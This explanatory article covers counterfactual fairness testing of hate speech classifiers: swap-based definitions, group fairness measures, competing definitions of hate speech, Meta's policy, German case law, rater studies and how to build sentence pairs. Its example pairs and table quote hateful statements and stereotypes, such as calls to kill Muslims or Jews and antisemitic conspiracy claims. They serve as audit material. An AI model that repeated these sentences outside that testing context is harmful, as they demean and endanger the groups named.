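# Counterfactual fairness for hate speech classifiers: testing whether changing the group changes the verdict

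## What the test asks and where it comes from

Counterfactual fairness, as researchers apply it to hate speech classifiers, is the requirement that a program's verdict on a sentence stay the same when the sentence names a different group and nothing else in it changes. A hate speech classifier is a program that sorts text into hateful and not hateful. Websites use such programs to decide which posts to hide, delete or pass to a human moderator. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, illustrate the requirement with two sentences: "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers". They hold that a fair classifier should judge both equally hateful, since the two share a structure and a level of negativity. A classifier that rated the first 98% likely to be hateful and the second only 10% would be unfair. (The percentages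 are an invented illustration, not a measurement.)

The two sentences form a counterfactual pair because they differ only in the group term, the word or phrase that names a social group. The same-structure test checks whether a classifier gives both sentences in such a pair the same verdict. It can be run without access to the classifier's internals or information about who wrote the text, but someone has to decide that the two sentences deserve the same label. A reader in the Netherlands, where Moroccans are a minority and the Dutch are not, might doubt that even for this pair.

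### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers first compute a raw score for the text, called the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A fixed S-shaped function converts the logit to a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold *t* for turning that score into a verdict. As *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes for scores in general, the verdict is "yes" when the score exceeds *t* and "no" otherwise, and moving *t* trades one kind of error for another.

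Current systems still work this way from the outside, whatever their internal design. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven of them in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. The dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral returned both a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no label, as did general-purpose language models such as GPT-4o when prompted. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, returned only the score, so users had to choose their own threshold.

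Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised Perspective API's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, a mix that no real website resembles. A score of 0.7 therefore usually doesn't mean that seven in ten such comments are hateful. Researchers turned these scores into labels at thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting which threshold they chose. A decade of published results relies on the service, which Jigsaw will switch off on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

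In the same-structure test, getting the same verdict and getting nearly the same score are separate requirements, and an audit has to state which one it checked. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A pair of sentences that scores 0.51 and 0.49 gets two different verdicts, although the scores are nearly equal. A pair that scores 0.95 and 0.55 gets the same verdict, although the gap is twenty times as large, and raising the threshold to 0.6 would give the two sentences different verdicts.

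A classifier can make two kinds of error: a false positive, where it flags harmless text, and a false negative, where it misses hateful text. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes the harm each causes. False negatives leave the people under attack with less protection than other users, and some of them leave the platform. False positives harm the people whose text is flagged, who lose posts, begin to censor themselves, or withdraw. These people often belong to the same group as those under attack, because people write about their own lives and use the words that describe them.

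Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) concerns an error of this second kind. The company had removed, as hateful conduct, an Instagram carousel in Brazilian Portuguese that honoured the love stories of older lesbian women. Two of the images used a reclaimed slur, one that its targets now use as a positive name for themselves. In June 2026 the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reported on five more users whose posts Meta had removed over slurs used self-referentially or positively. Meta reversed those decisions after the Board raised them. The loss to the speaker is the same whether a person or a program made the initial decision.

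False positives are also common in current models. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that human annotators flagged 2.4% of a set of random posts. The model gemma3 flagged 28.1% or 55.1% of them, depending on the kind of examples given with its instructions, while Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6%.

A flag can be called "false" only if there is a right answer, and people disagree on the right answer for some text. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about posts containing slurs against their own groups. The annotators' agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

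### The word "gay" in the training data

The test arose because Jigsaw found that early versions of its own toxicity classifier gave high scores to plainly harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) worked with this classifier in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. The team had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled toxic or not. Toxicity is broader than hate speech because it covers any rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to drive people out of a discussion, whether or not it targets a group.

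Dixon and colleagues traced the error to the training comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. The figures were 0.8% and 0.2% for "homosexual", and 0.3% and 0.06% for "queer". For "white" they were closer, at 0.9% and 0.7%.

In a test sample from the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same rate, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005), compared with about 12% of those containing "white". These figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. A program that learns from such data can reduce its errors by treating the word "gay" itself as a sign of toxicity. The training set had too few harmless comments containing the word to penalise that shortcut.

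Dixon and colleagues called this unintended bias and kept "unfair" for the effect on people, which depends on how a website uses the score. If the site deletes everything above a threshold, the bias harms people who want to write about gay life. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" appear first and everyone else waits. If the site publishes all comments in one batch after review, the bias may harm no author.

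The team measured the bias by comparing error rates across comments containing different group terms. This is a group fairness measure, meaning that it compares statistics over whole collections of text. Two such measures recur in the literature. Demographic parity requires a classifier to flag the same share of the texts naming each group. Equality of odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced as "equalized odds", requires the false positive and false negative rates to each be the same for texts naming each group.

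Demographic parity suits hate speech detection badly because even a classifier that labelled every post correctly could violate it. If users attack one group far more often than another, that classifier would flag a larger share of the posts about the first group. A perfect classifier does satisfy equality of odds. But both measures use only the joint statistics of group, true label and verdict, and Hardt and colleagues proved that these statistics can be identical in situations that call for different judgements about fairness.

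Recent figures show this limitation. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails, the classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs, on web sentences that at least one older filter had flagged. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Meta's Llama-Guard, the rates were 38.1% and 21.5%. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences, weighted towards cases where the systems disagreed, and would have kept 91.3% of the sentences the guardrails flagged.

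The guardrails do over-flag sentences about transgender people, but the cause is unclear. Those sentences also differed in other words from the ones they were compared with, and the guardrails' verdicts tended to match those of a blocklist of sexual vocabulary, so other words may account for part of the gap. Isolating the effect of the group term requires changing only that term and keeping the rest of the sentence the same.

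### The definition for persons

The general idea of fairness as a comparison with a changed case comes from work on decisions about people, such as loans, insurance and admissions. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair towards an individual if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Their formal version reads:

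$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid A = a, X = x) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid A = a, X = x)$$

The equation must hold for every possible prediction *y* and every value *a'* that the attribute can take. The symbols mean the following:

- *A* is the protected attribute, for example race. The person's actual value is *a*, and *a'* is the alternative.
- *X* stands for the other facts on record about the person, and *x* for their actual values.
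- *U* stands for background variables: facts about the person that nobody recorded and that *A* does not influence.
- Ŷ is the prediction or decision. The hat distinguishes it from *Y*, the true outcome.
- The subscript *A* ← *a'* marks an intervention. It means "set *A* to *a'* and let everything that depends on *A* change accordingly".
- *P*( … | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*) is a probability given what is known about the actual person. The same condition stands on both sides, because both sides concern the same individual.

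Computing the right-hand side takes three steps. The first is to infer the probable values of the background variables from the person's actual record. The second is to replace the attribute's value with *a'*. The third is to work out what the rest of the record would then have been, and apply the predictor to the altered record.

In a toy model from the same paper, *X* = *A* + *U*. If a person has *A* = 1 and *X* = 3, then *U* must be 2. Changing *A* to 0 while keeping *U* at 2 lowers *X* to 2. A predictor that outputs *X* changes from 3 to 2, so it is unfair. A predictor that outputs *X* − *A* gives 2 both times, so it is fair even though it uses the protected attribute *A*.

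In the paper's insurance example, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive driving, which the insurer cannot observe, causes accidents and also leads people to prefer red cars. Members of one race buy red cars more often for reasons unrelated to how they drive. Here aggressiveness is *U*, the colour of the car is *X*, and race is *A*. Pricing on colour alone charges members of that race more, even though they are no likelier to crash and race is not in the formula. If a person's race were different, their chance of owning a red car would change, and so would their price. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the record, which Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness, therefore does not satisfy the definition. In a linear model, an insurer could satisfy it by using race and colour together to separate the two reasons for buying red.

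Applying the definition requires a causal model that states which facts depend on the attribute and how. Kusner and colleagues concede that the assumptions in such a model are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable. The definition also does not require accuracy, so a predictor that gives everyone the same answer satisfies it.

In their work on hate speech, Bauer and colleagues write counterfactual fairness as Pr(Ŷ | *A* = *a₁*) = Pr(Ŷ | *A* = *a₂*). As written, this is demographic parity, because it compares all the cases that have one attribute value with all the cases that have another. It omits the intervention and the condition on *x*, which are needed to compare a case with a changed version of itself. Their experiments do make that comparison by using swapped sentences, so the error is only in the notation.

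### The definition for text

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, carried the idea over to sentences. Their starting point was a toxicity classifier that scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. The same sentence scored 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.04 with "Christian". They call a classifier *f* counterfactually fair if

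$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

Here *x* is a whole text rather than a list of facts about a person, and *f*(*x*) is its score. The rule Φ produces altered versions of *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the set of those versions. The tolerance ε is the largest difference in score the tester will accept. With ε at 0.1, the classifier above passes on "straight" and "Christian", whose scores differ by 0.02, but fails by a wide margin on "gay" and "straight".

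This first definition leaves the rule Φ open, so an altered version could in principle be a thorough rewriting of the text. The second definition, counterfactual token fairness (CTF), uses a simple rule. The tester lists group terms, and for each pair on the list, the rule swaps the two terms wherever they occur in the text. Φ(*x*) is the set of results for all pairs. Garg and colleagues used a list of 50 terms from Dixon and colleagues, so a sentence containing one of them has 49 altered versions.

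A text that contains no term from the list has no altered versions and passes automatically. This excludes a good deal of hate speech from the test. For example, Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit quotes a sentence that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin without naming a group.

Taken strictly, both definitions mean that a classifier fails if even one pair exceeds the tolerance. In practice, researchers report an average difference, the CTF gap. Because the condition applies to scores, a classifier can meet it for any ε above zero and still give the two texts in a pair different verdicts, if their scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

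The text version of the test attaches the attribute to a sentence, whereas Kusner and colleagues' definition attaches it to a person about whom someone makes a decision. This avoids an old dispute over whether it makes sense to imagine a particular person with a different race, given how much of a life race shapes, because replacing one word with another is a well-defined operation that anyone can repeat. But the test now considers only the people a text mentions and not its author, so a classifier could treat every group term identically and still flag African-American English more often than other dialects.

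The two methods also treat the rest of the record differently. When Kusner and colleagues change a person's race, the colour of the person's car may change too, whereas Garg and colleagues change only the group term and leave every other word in place. But people choose other words to fit the group. Garg and colleagues observe that someone who writes "Christians go to church" would write "Jews go to temple" if the subject were Jews. Swapping only the group term produces "Jews go to church", which few people would write, so a classifier's score for it may reflect the sentence's oddness as much as the group.

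Some unfair classifiers also pass the swap test. A classifier that ignores all group terms but has learned to treat "temple" or "mosque" as a sign of toxicity passes CTF perfectly, since no swap changes those words. It fails under the fuller definition, because a text about another group would have contained "church". The insurer that deleted race from its forms but priced by car colour had the same flaw. Kusner and colleagues rejected this approach, called fairness through unawareness, for people, but it is enough to pass the token test for text. Garg and colleagues present CTF as a first step that catches a subset of the problems, and it does catch the one with "Some people are gay".

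A classifier can also satisfy either CTF or equality of odds while completely failing the other. In a dataset where every comment about Christians concerns holidays and every comment about Muslims concerns air travel, a classifier could label all the comments correctly, and so satisfy equality of odds, but get every one wrong once the two words are swapped. Another classifier could satisfy CTF by giving identical scores to both versions of every comment, but label only the holiday comments correctly.

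Both definitions assume that the two sentences should receive the same score, but Garg and colleagues restrict this assumption. In their example, "That's so gay" is a familiar insult and "That's so straight" is not, though the swap rule treats them like any other pair. Garg and colleagues call such cases asymmetric counterfactuals and would have the rule Φ leave them out, so someone has to recognise them before the test begins.

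## Deciding which sentence pairs deserve the same label

Bauer and colleagues' judgement about the Moroccans and the Dutch rests on a short argument:

1. The two sentences share a structure and are equally negative about the group they name.
2. Whether a sentence about a group is hateful depends only on its structure and its negativity.
3. Therefore the two sentences are equally hateful, and a fair classifier gives them the same verdict.

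Premise 2 is a claim about what "hateful" means, so rereading the two sentences won't settle it. Someone who defines hate speech as an attack on people for their national origin will accept it, because Dutch and Moroccan are both national origins, but someone who thinks the target must be a group that already faces discrimination will reject it, at least for readers in the Netherlands. Premise 1 can also fail, because changing one word sometimes changes the force of the words around it.

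### Two definitions of hate speech

A symmetric definition of hate speech covers attacks based on any of a list of characteristics, such as race, religion and sex, and applies equally to majority and minority groups. Under an asymmetric definition, a group's vulnerability or history of persecution is part of what makes an attack hateful, so the same words can be hateful about one group and merely unpleasant about another.

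The case for a symmetric rule, which labels attacks the same way whichever group they target, is partly about equality, because a white man attacked for his race can no more change it than a Black man can. The case is also practical, because an asymmetric rule requires moderators to rank groups by vulnerability as well as judge the sentence, and the ranking changes with place and time. Moroccans, for example, are a minority in Rotterdam and the majority in Rabat, and a website may serve both cities with one classifier. An asymmetric rule also gives whoever maintains the list of vulnerable groups power over what everyone else may say.

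The case for asymmetric labels is that hate speech gets separate treatment because it can drive a group out of public life or prepare the way for violence, even though plenty of other abuse is ruder. The likelihood of such harm depends on what has already happened to the group. People who called Jews vermin went on to murder them, whereas "Swedes are vermin" has no comparable history. On this view, giving both sentences the same label ignores the difference in danger that the label was meant to record. Garg and colleagues warn that demanding equal predictions can harm the more vulnerable group. A classifier can equalise two scores by lowering the higher one, and it may then miss attacks it used to catch.

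The two sides disagree about whether the label should record what a sentence asserts or its likely effects. Actual rulebooks tend to combine both criteria.

### What Meta's rules treat alike

Meta rewrote *Hateful conduct*, its policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, in January 2025. The policy's core rule is symmetric. It forbids direct attacks on people based on race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. Moroccans and the Dutch fall under the same item on that list. Calling all Moroccans or all Dutch people troublemakers would presumably count as an insult about character, which the policy forbids for both groups.

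Two of the policy's definitions refer to history. The policy describes slurs as words that create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation, often because of their ties to past discrimination, oppression and violence. It defines harmful stereotypes as dehumanising comparisons that have historically been used to attack, intimidate or exclude particular groups. Its examples include the claim that Jewish people control financial, political or media institutions, and comparisons of Black people to farm equipment. Under this definition, a group without such a history cannot be the target of a harmful stereotype.

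The policy also gives some characteristics less protection than others. It forbids insults about mental illness but permits "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Users may argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs. They may argue the same about gay people on religious grounds. They may also call for excluding one sex from bathrooms, sports leagues and certain schools. Meta allows some cursing at men or women after a romantic break-up.

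The policy therefore allows "Gay people are mentally ill" but prohibits "Muslims are mentally ill", so a classifier that applied it perfectly would fail the same-structure test on this pair. Before the rewrite, the policy forbade calling any protected group mentally ill, and both sentences deserved the same label. On a test set built in 2024, the correct verdicts would now count as a failure.

Swapping "gay" for "straight" would not reveal the exception, because it also covers "Straight people are mentally ill". Although the rule's wording treats sexual orientations alike, its effect is lopsided, because few people post that sentence about straight people. The policy also justifies the exception by citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, objected that the new rules expressly allow anti-LGBTQ speech.

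Whether two terms are interchangeable sometimes depends on the rest of the sentence. Meta protects refugees and migrants only from the most severe attacks, such as comparisons to insects. "Refugees are cockroaches" and "Syrians are cockroaches" both break its rules. "Syrians are stupid" also breaks them, but "Refugees are stupid" does not. An auditor therefore cannot approve a list of term pairs once and apply it to every sentence.

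### A majority before the German courts

Section 130 of Germany's criminal code punishes incitement to hatred against national, racial, religious and ethnic groups, and against "segments of the population". Germans have argued over whether those segments include a majority, although the text appears to treat all groups alike.

In 2018 the far-right party AfD introduced a bill to change German hate speech law. Its sponsor said the aim was to protect Germans too, according to DW's *AfD tries to redefine German hate speech laws*. In the bill (Deutscher Bundestag, *Drucksache 19/1842*, 2018), the party complains that courts recognise workers, farmers, communists, dark-skinned people, foreigners and refugees as segments of the population but have denied Germans similar protection. It adds that most of the legal literature rejects the idea of incitement against Germans. The party was arguing for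 its own bill, so its account is weak evidence of what the courts would do.

A Cologne court considered a related question in June 2020, in the case of a man whose website described women as "second class people" and "closer to animals". A case note, *Volksverhetzung* (2021), recounts that a local court in Bonn convicted him on six counts and that the regional court then acquitted him. The regional court called the statute's phrase about segments of the population rather vague and relied on the statute's history. According to DW's *German court* (2020), it had read the law as protecting minorities, which women are not. The Cologne judges sent the case back for retrial, holding that the law's application could hardly depend on "coincidences of possibly changing majorities".

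This reasoning favours the symmetric reading, because if a group's size is legally irrelevant, there is no ground for excluding a larger group. The reasoning would seem to cover men as well, and perhaps Germans, though the case decided neither question. Someone labelling test sentences under German law could treat "women" and "men" alike with some confidence, but would have much less confidence in doing the same for "foreigners" and "Germans".

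### Swaps that change more than the group

Some swaps produce sentences that deserve different labels even under a symmetric definition. These are the clearest asymmetric counterfactuals.

"That's so gay" and "That's so straight" have the same grammatical structure, but only the first is an established insult. They are not equally negative, so premise 1 fails.

A stereotype can be specific to one group. "Jews control the banks" is hateful because it repeats a conspiracy theory that has been used to justify persecution. Replacing "Jews" with "Norwegians" removes that allusion and leaves an odd remark that could be true of banks in Norway.

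Some demands make sense only for certain targets. "Immigrants should go back to their countries" is a familiar call for exclusion. Replacing "immigrants" with "women" implies that women come from somewhere else, and readers can't tell whether the new sentence refers to foreign women or is a mistake. People who want women out of public life tell them to go back to the kitchen, but swapping group terms can't produce that sentence.

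Slurs are hard to swap because the word itself expresses contempt. Replacing a slur for Black people with "white people" changes the group but also removes the contempt. Replacing it with an insulting word for white people keeps some of the contempt, but the two words aren't equivalent because no such word in English has a comparable history.

Garg and colleagues propose avoiding most of these cases, without reading every pair, by concentrating on comments that human raters have labelled non-toxic. With a list of 50 terms that includes both "Norwegians" and "Jews", the sentence about Norwegian bankers has 49 altered versions. Nearly all are as harmless as the original, so requiring equal scores is wrong for only one or two of them. If the original is the sentence about Jews, nearly all 49 versions deserve a lower score than it does, so the same requirement is almost always wrong. Garg and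 colleagues also expect stereotypes to appear more often in toxic comments about the stereotyped group than in harmless comments about another group.

They offer this as a hypothesis. Acting on it means testing on harmless comments, which can expose false positives but cannot show whether a classifier misses attacks on some groups more often than attacks on others.

### Pairs that match on toxicity and differ on hate

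The heuristic relies on toxicity labels, which do not always agree with hate labels. "Lawyers are vermin" and "Jews are vermin" are both toxic because they are rude enough to drive people from a discussion. Under Meta's policy, only the sentence about Jews is a hateful attack, because the policy protects occupation only when it is combined with a protected characteristic. Two sentences that deserve the same label from a toxicity classifier may therefore deserve different labels from a hate speech classifier.

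Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025), in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, make a similar distinction. They use "abuse" for threats, incitement, dehumanising slurs and derogatory attacks in general, and "hate" for such content when it targets protected identities like ethnicity, religion or gender. One of their test sentences calls either Democrats or Republicans vermin in human form. Both versions are abuse, and replacing the party with "Muslims" would make the sentence hate.

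Two sentences can also be equally hateful but differ in toxicity, because toxicity depends on how readers react, and so on who the readers are. Under a symmetric definition of hate speech, "Men are stupid" and "Women are stupid" are equally hateful. But on a forum where women are few and have heard the insult many times, the sentence about women may drive more people away, which would make it more toxic.

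### How people judge the same words about different groups

Surveys cannot settle which definition is right, but they do indicate what labels raters are likely to produce when nobody gives them a definition.

*Expression at the edge* (Abramitzky, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2024 survey of 3,065 American college students about statements by a fictitious professor. The professor said either that a randomly chosen group plays the victim to get special treatment or that the US would be a better place without it. Compared with statements about white people, support for suspending or firing the professor was 33 percentage points higher when the target was Black people, 23 points higher for Jewish people, 22 for Muslims and 13 for transgender people. The harsher statement raised support by 24 points over the milder one, so changing the group could affect support more than changing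 the wording.

By contrast, the students treated two minorities, Jews and Muslims, almost equally. When the speaker was a student, they were only about 3 points less likely to call a statement hate speech if it was about Muslims rather than Jews. When asked about the principle, 64% wanted rules on offensive speech to consider the target's identity, and about a third wanted rules that ignore it. Neither definition is therefore universally accepted, at least among American students.

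Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 13,475 people in ten countries for *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* and found much smaller differences. They showed each person a post that demanded punishment for "those filthy animals". When the attack concerned skin colour or ethnicity, 74.2% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, compared with 71.9% for sexual orientation and 69.2% for gender. The spread was wider in the US, from about 48% for gender to 60% for ethnicity.

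The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Theocharis and colleagues described the target only as someone whose ethnicity, gender or orientation differed from the attacker's, so respondents never learned whether the target belonged to a majority or a minority. That contrast produced the largest gap among the American students. Each respondent also saw only one version of the post, so the percentages for ethnicity, gender and orientation come from different people. Finally, the post was so extreme that the target's identity could have had little effect on the answers.

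*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 experiment in Germany and the US in which severity also affected people's ratings more than the target did. On a 100-point scale, people rated calls for extreme violence 42 points more hateful than moderate discrimination. They rated posts against Muslim immigrants 7 points higher, and posts against women 4 points higher, than posts against conservatives. Only the insults and threats used the same words for every target. The researchers adapted the other posts to each group, so some of the differences between targets may come from the wording.

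### How the rater's own group matters

Enock and colleagues ran five experiments in the US in 2023 in which participants flagged mock comments that they would normally report. In most of the experiments, the two versions of each comment differed only in the group under attack, so they were strict counterfactual pairs. Across the experiments, participants were between 17% and 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own side than abuse of the other side. The bias differed by party. Republicans flagged 54.9% of the abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of the abuse aimed at Democrats, while Democrats flagged about 46% of each.

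Race can divide raters in the same way. In *A Tale of Two Tweets*, Black participants wanted harsher consequences for anti-Black tweets than for anti-White ones, with ratings averaging 4.64 and 3.24. White participants' average ratings, 3.62 and 3.36, did not differ reliably. If these participants had labelled test pairs, the Black raters would have called the pairs asymmetric and the White raters would have called them matched.

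In *Perceiving and Countering Hate*, Ping, Hawdon and Rho (2024) asked 458 people to rate real hate posts. Raters who shared the target's identity rated the posts as somewhat more hateful. Differences between posts accounted for 19% of the variation in ratings, and differences between raters accounted for 23%. All the posts were hateful to begin with, which limits how much of the variation could come from differences between them, but the share due to raters is still large.

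These differences carry over into any system that learns from people's judgements. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) analysed removal decisions by 16,221 American raters on 102,463 comments. With other traits held constant, the predicted chance that a rater would want the same comment removed was 33% for women and 30% for men. By race, it was 35% for Black raters and 39% for Asian raters.

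Chen and Lee then simulated moderation teams with different mixes of members and measured how much of the toxicity perceived by each group a team would remove. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users got less protection than others until people like them made up about 40% of the team, far above their share of the population. When raters judge each pair by majority vote, the labels will probably also give too little weight to the views of groups with few raters. It therefore helps to give raters a written definition and to record which groups they belong to.

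### Whether a group can be swapped at all

A more basic objection is that the comparison makes no sense. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) build on the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann's argument that counterfactual causal models are the wrong tool for detecting discrimination. They consider Nora, a Latina applicant whom a school has rejected. Asking whether the school would have admitted her if she had not been Latina means changing her race while keeping everything else about her the same, which assumes that race can be separated from the rest of a person.

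Kasirzadeh and Smart test that assumption against three accounts of race:

- Racial sceptics hold that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change.
- Constructivists hold that history and power created races. Ancestry and appearance mark a person's race, but its content is a place in a hierarchy, and moving Nora to another place would change much of what has happened to her.
- Biological essentialists treat race as a set of inherited physical features. Only this account allows a clean swap, and Kasirzadeh and Smart reject it as scientifically outdated.

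They add that one can imagine many versions of Nora who are not Latina, and people with different views of society will disagree about which is most similar to the real one. For example, would she have grown up on the same street or gone to the same school?

Garg and colleagues reply to Kohler-Hausmann that they change only words in a text, not anyone's identity. This works as a defence of the procedure, but the test also depends on the claim that both sentences deserve the same label, and the constructivist objection applies to that claim. If "Moroccans", in the Netherlands, names people partly by their place in a hierarchy, swapping the name also changes the place. A suspicious majority will hear the sentence about Moroccans as confirmation of what it already believed, and the sentence about the Dutch as a claim that the majority itself is a nuisance.

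The reply holds for sentences whose label does not depend on the group's position. "I am a gay man" and "I am a straight man" are harmless on any account of sexual orientation, and Jigsaw's early classifier was wrong to score the first as toxic. For attacks, the group's position may be part of what makes the sentence hateful, and whether to count it depends on which of the two definitions one chooses. The similarity problem also arises in text, where it is unclear whether "Christians go to church" should be compared with "Jews go to church" or "Jews go to temple".

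Kasirzadeh and Smart ask designers to state their assumptions rather than give up counterfactuals. These assumptions include what designers take the category to be, whom they consulted about it and what they count as similar.

### A decision table

The tester therefore writes down the definition, has raters label each sentence without seeing its partner, and then checks whether the labels agree. Pairs that should have the same label go into the same-structure test. Pairs that should have different labels are useful for a reverse check, because a classifier that ignores group terms altogether will get them wrong. The table shows which pairs need different labels under Meta's current rules, and other rules could change that.

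| Hate labels | Pair | Reason | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must match | "My neighbour is Muslim" / "My neighbour is Christian" | Both are harmless under either definition | Same-structure test |
| Must match | "All Muslims should be killed" / "All Jews should be killed" | Both definitions protect both groups, and the threat is the same | Same-structure test |
| May differ | "All Moroccans are troublemakers" / "All Dutch are troublemakers" | They match under a symmetric definition and can differ under an asymmetric one | Test only after choosing a definition |
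| May differ | "That's so gay" / "That's so straight" | Only one is an established insult, and rulebooks may or may not treat it as hateful | Label by hand or leave out |
| May differ | "Immigrants should go back to their countries" / "Women should go back to their countries" | The sentence about women has no clear meaning | Leave out |
| Must differ | "Jews control the banks" / "Norwegians control the banks" | Only one repeats a stereotype with a history of persecution | Reverse check |
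| Must differ | "No Jews in this changing room" / "No men in this changing room" | The policy permits separation by sex in such spaces but not by religion | Reverse check |
| Must differ | "Jews are vermin" / "Lawyers are vermin" | Occupation alone is not a protected characteristic | Reverse check for hate; same-structure test for toxicity |

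## Building the sentence pairs

After choosing a definition, the tester has to pick group terms, find sentences to put them in (called carrier sentences), make the swaps and check the results. A mistake at any of these steps shows up as a difference in scores, and the tester can't tell from the scores alone whether the classifier or the pair caused it.

### Choosing the group terms

A classifier can fail the test only on groups that the list includes. Garg and colleagues used a list of 50 terms, of which 47 are single words and three are two-word phrases. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) uses a longer list that separates adjectives from nouns, so that an adjective can usually replace an adjective. Its coverage is uneven, with 18 words for women, three for Muslims ("Muslim", "Shia" and "Sunni") and one for Hindus. It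 also has some odd entries, such as "pregnant" for women and "Filipina" for Latinos. The program picks a replacement at random from the new group's words, so "my pregnant sister" could become "my manly grandpa", which changes much more than the person's sex.

A translated list of groups will cover the wrong ones. Bauer and colleagues wrote their own list for Dutch because Moroccans would have no obvious place on an American one. They left out Sikhs as irrelevant to Dutch hate speech.

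Some lists contain no majority groups. HateCheck, a published set of test sentences, covers women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Wang and Song (2026) used it to audit four language models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. Such a list can show that a classifier protects one of these groups less than another, but it could not have shown that Jigsaw's early classifier scored "gay" far above "straight". There is little reason to leave majorities out of harmless sentences, but whether to include them in attacks depends on the chosen definition of hate speech.

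One drawback of majority terms is that people seldom use them. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, point out that people write "transgender athletes" but call other athletes just "athletes". A sentence about "cisgender athletes" is therefore still about transgender issues, and a classifier that reacts to the issue may score both versions alike. The tester can avoid this problem by adding a third version that just says "athletes".

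### Swapping within a category or across categories

Swaps within a category, such as one religion for another, usually make more sense than swaps across categories. Dorner and colleagues allowed both. One of their pairs replaces "you boys" with "you Hindus" in a question about going fishing on vacation. Annotators often rejected pairs like this one, because "you Hindus" can sound mocking where "you boys" does not.

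But a swap within a category can hide a problem, as an experiment by Fryer and colleagues suggests. They took harmless comments that mentioned Islam, altered them in several ways, and scored the originals and the altered versions with Perspective API. Replacing each Muslim term with a Christian counterpart lowered the score by 0.08 on average. Asking Google's language model LaMDA to "make this not about Muslims", which left it free to drop religion altogether, lowered the score by 0.15. Deleting the Muslim terms lowered it by 0.17.

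Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier treated every mention of religion as somewhat toxic. If so, replacing Muslims with Christians leaves most of the error in both sentences, and it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The tester can't spot this problem by reading the pair, because the Christian version sounds natural. Results by topic fit this explanation. Substitution lowered scores by only 0.04 for comments about Judaism and 0.05 for comments about Islam, but by 0.28 for comments about sexual orientation, where "gay" became "straight". However, each average is based on only 10 to 16 pairs.

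The larger drop with LaMDA may also have other causes. The averages cover only the versions that human raters accepted, so the methods were not compared on exactly the same comments. LaMDA also changed more of the content, so some of the drop may come from the new subject. It turned "Some people are born transgender" into "Some people are born left-handed", and in another comment it replaced the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia and Qatar with the Democrats, the Republicans and the Supreme Court. A tester can separate the two effects by building both a Christian version, to compare two religions, and a version without religion, to measure the effect of mentioning one at all.

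### Choosing the carrier sentences

A template is a sentence with a blank for the group term, such as "All [group] are troublemakers". Templates are useful because the tester can write them so that the other words determine the correct label, whichever group fills the blank. Combining a few dozen templates with a long list of terms produces thousands of sentences with very little effort.

Wang and Song found that only 421 of the 553 HateCheck templates that name a group appear in identical form for all seven groups. Most of the other 132 test reclaimed slurs or harmless words that look like slurs, which exist only for some groups. Including them distorts the comparison. The model GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. On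 the shared templates, the difference between Black people and the average of the other groups was 3.6 percentage points. Errors on reclaimed slurs matter, but they don't show that the model treats the same sentence differently when the group changes.

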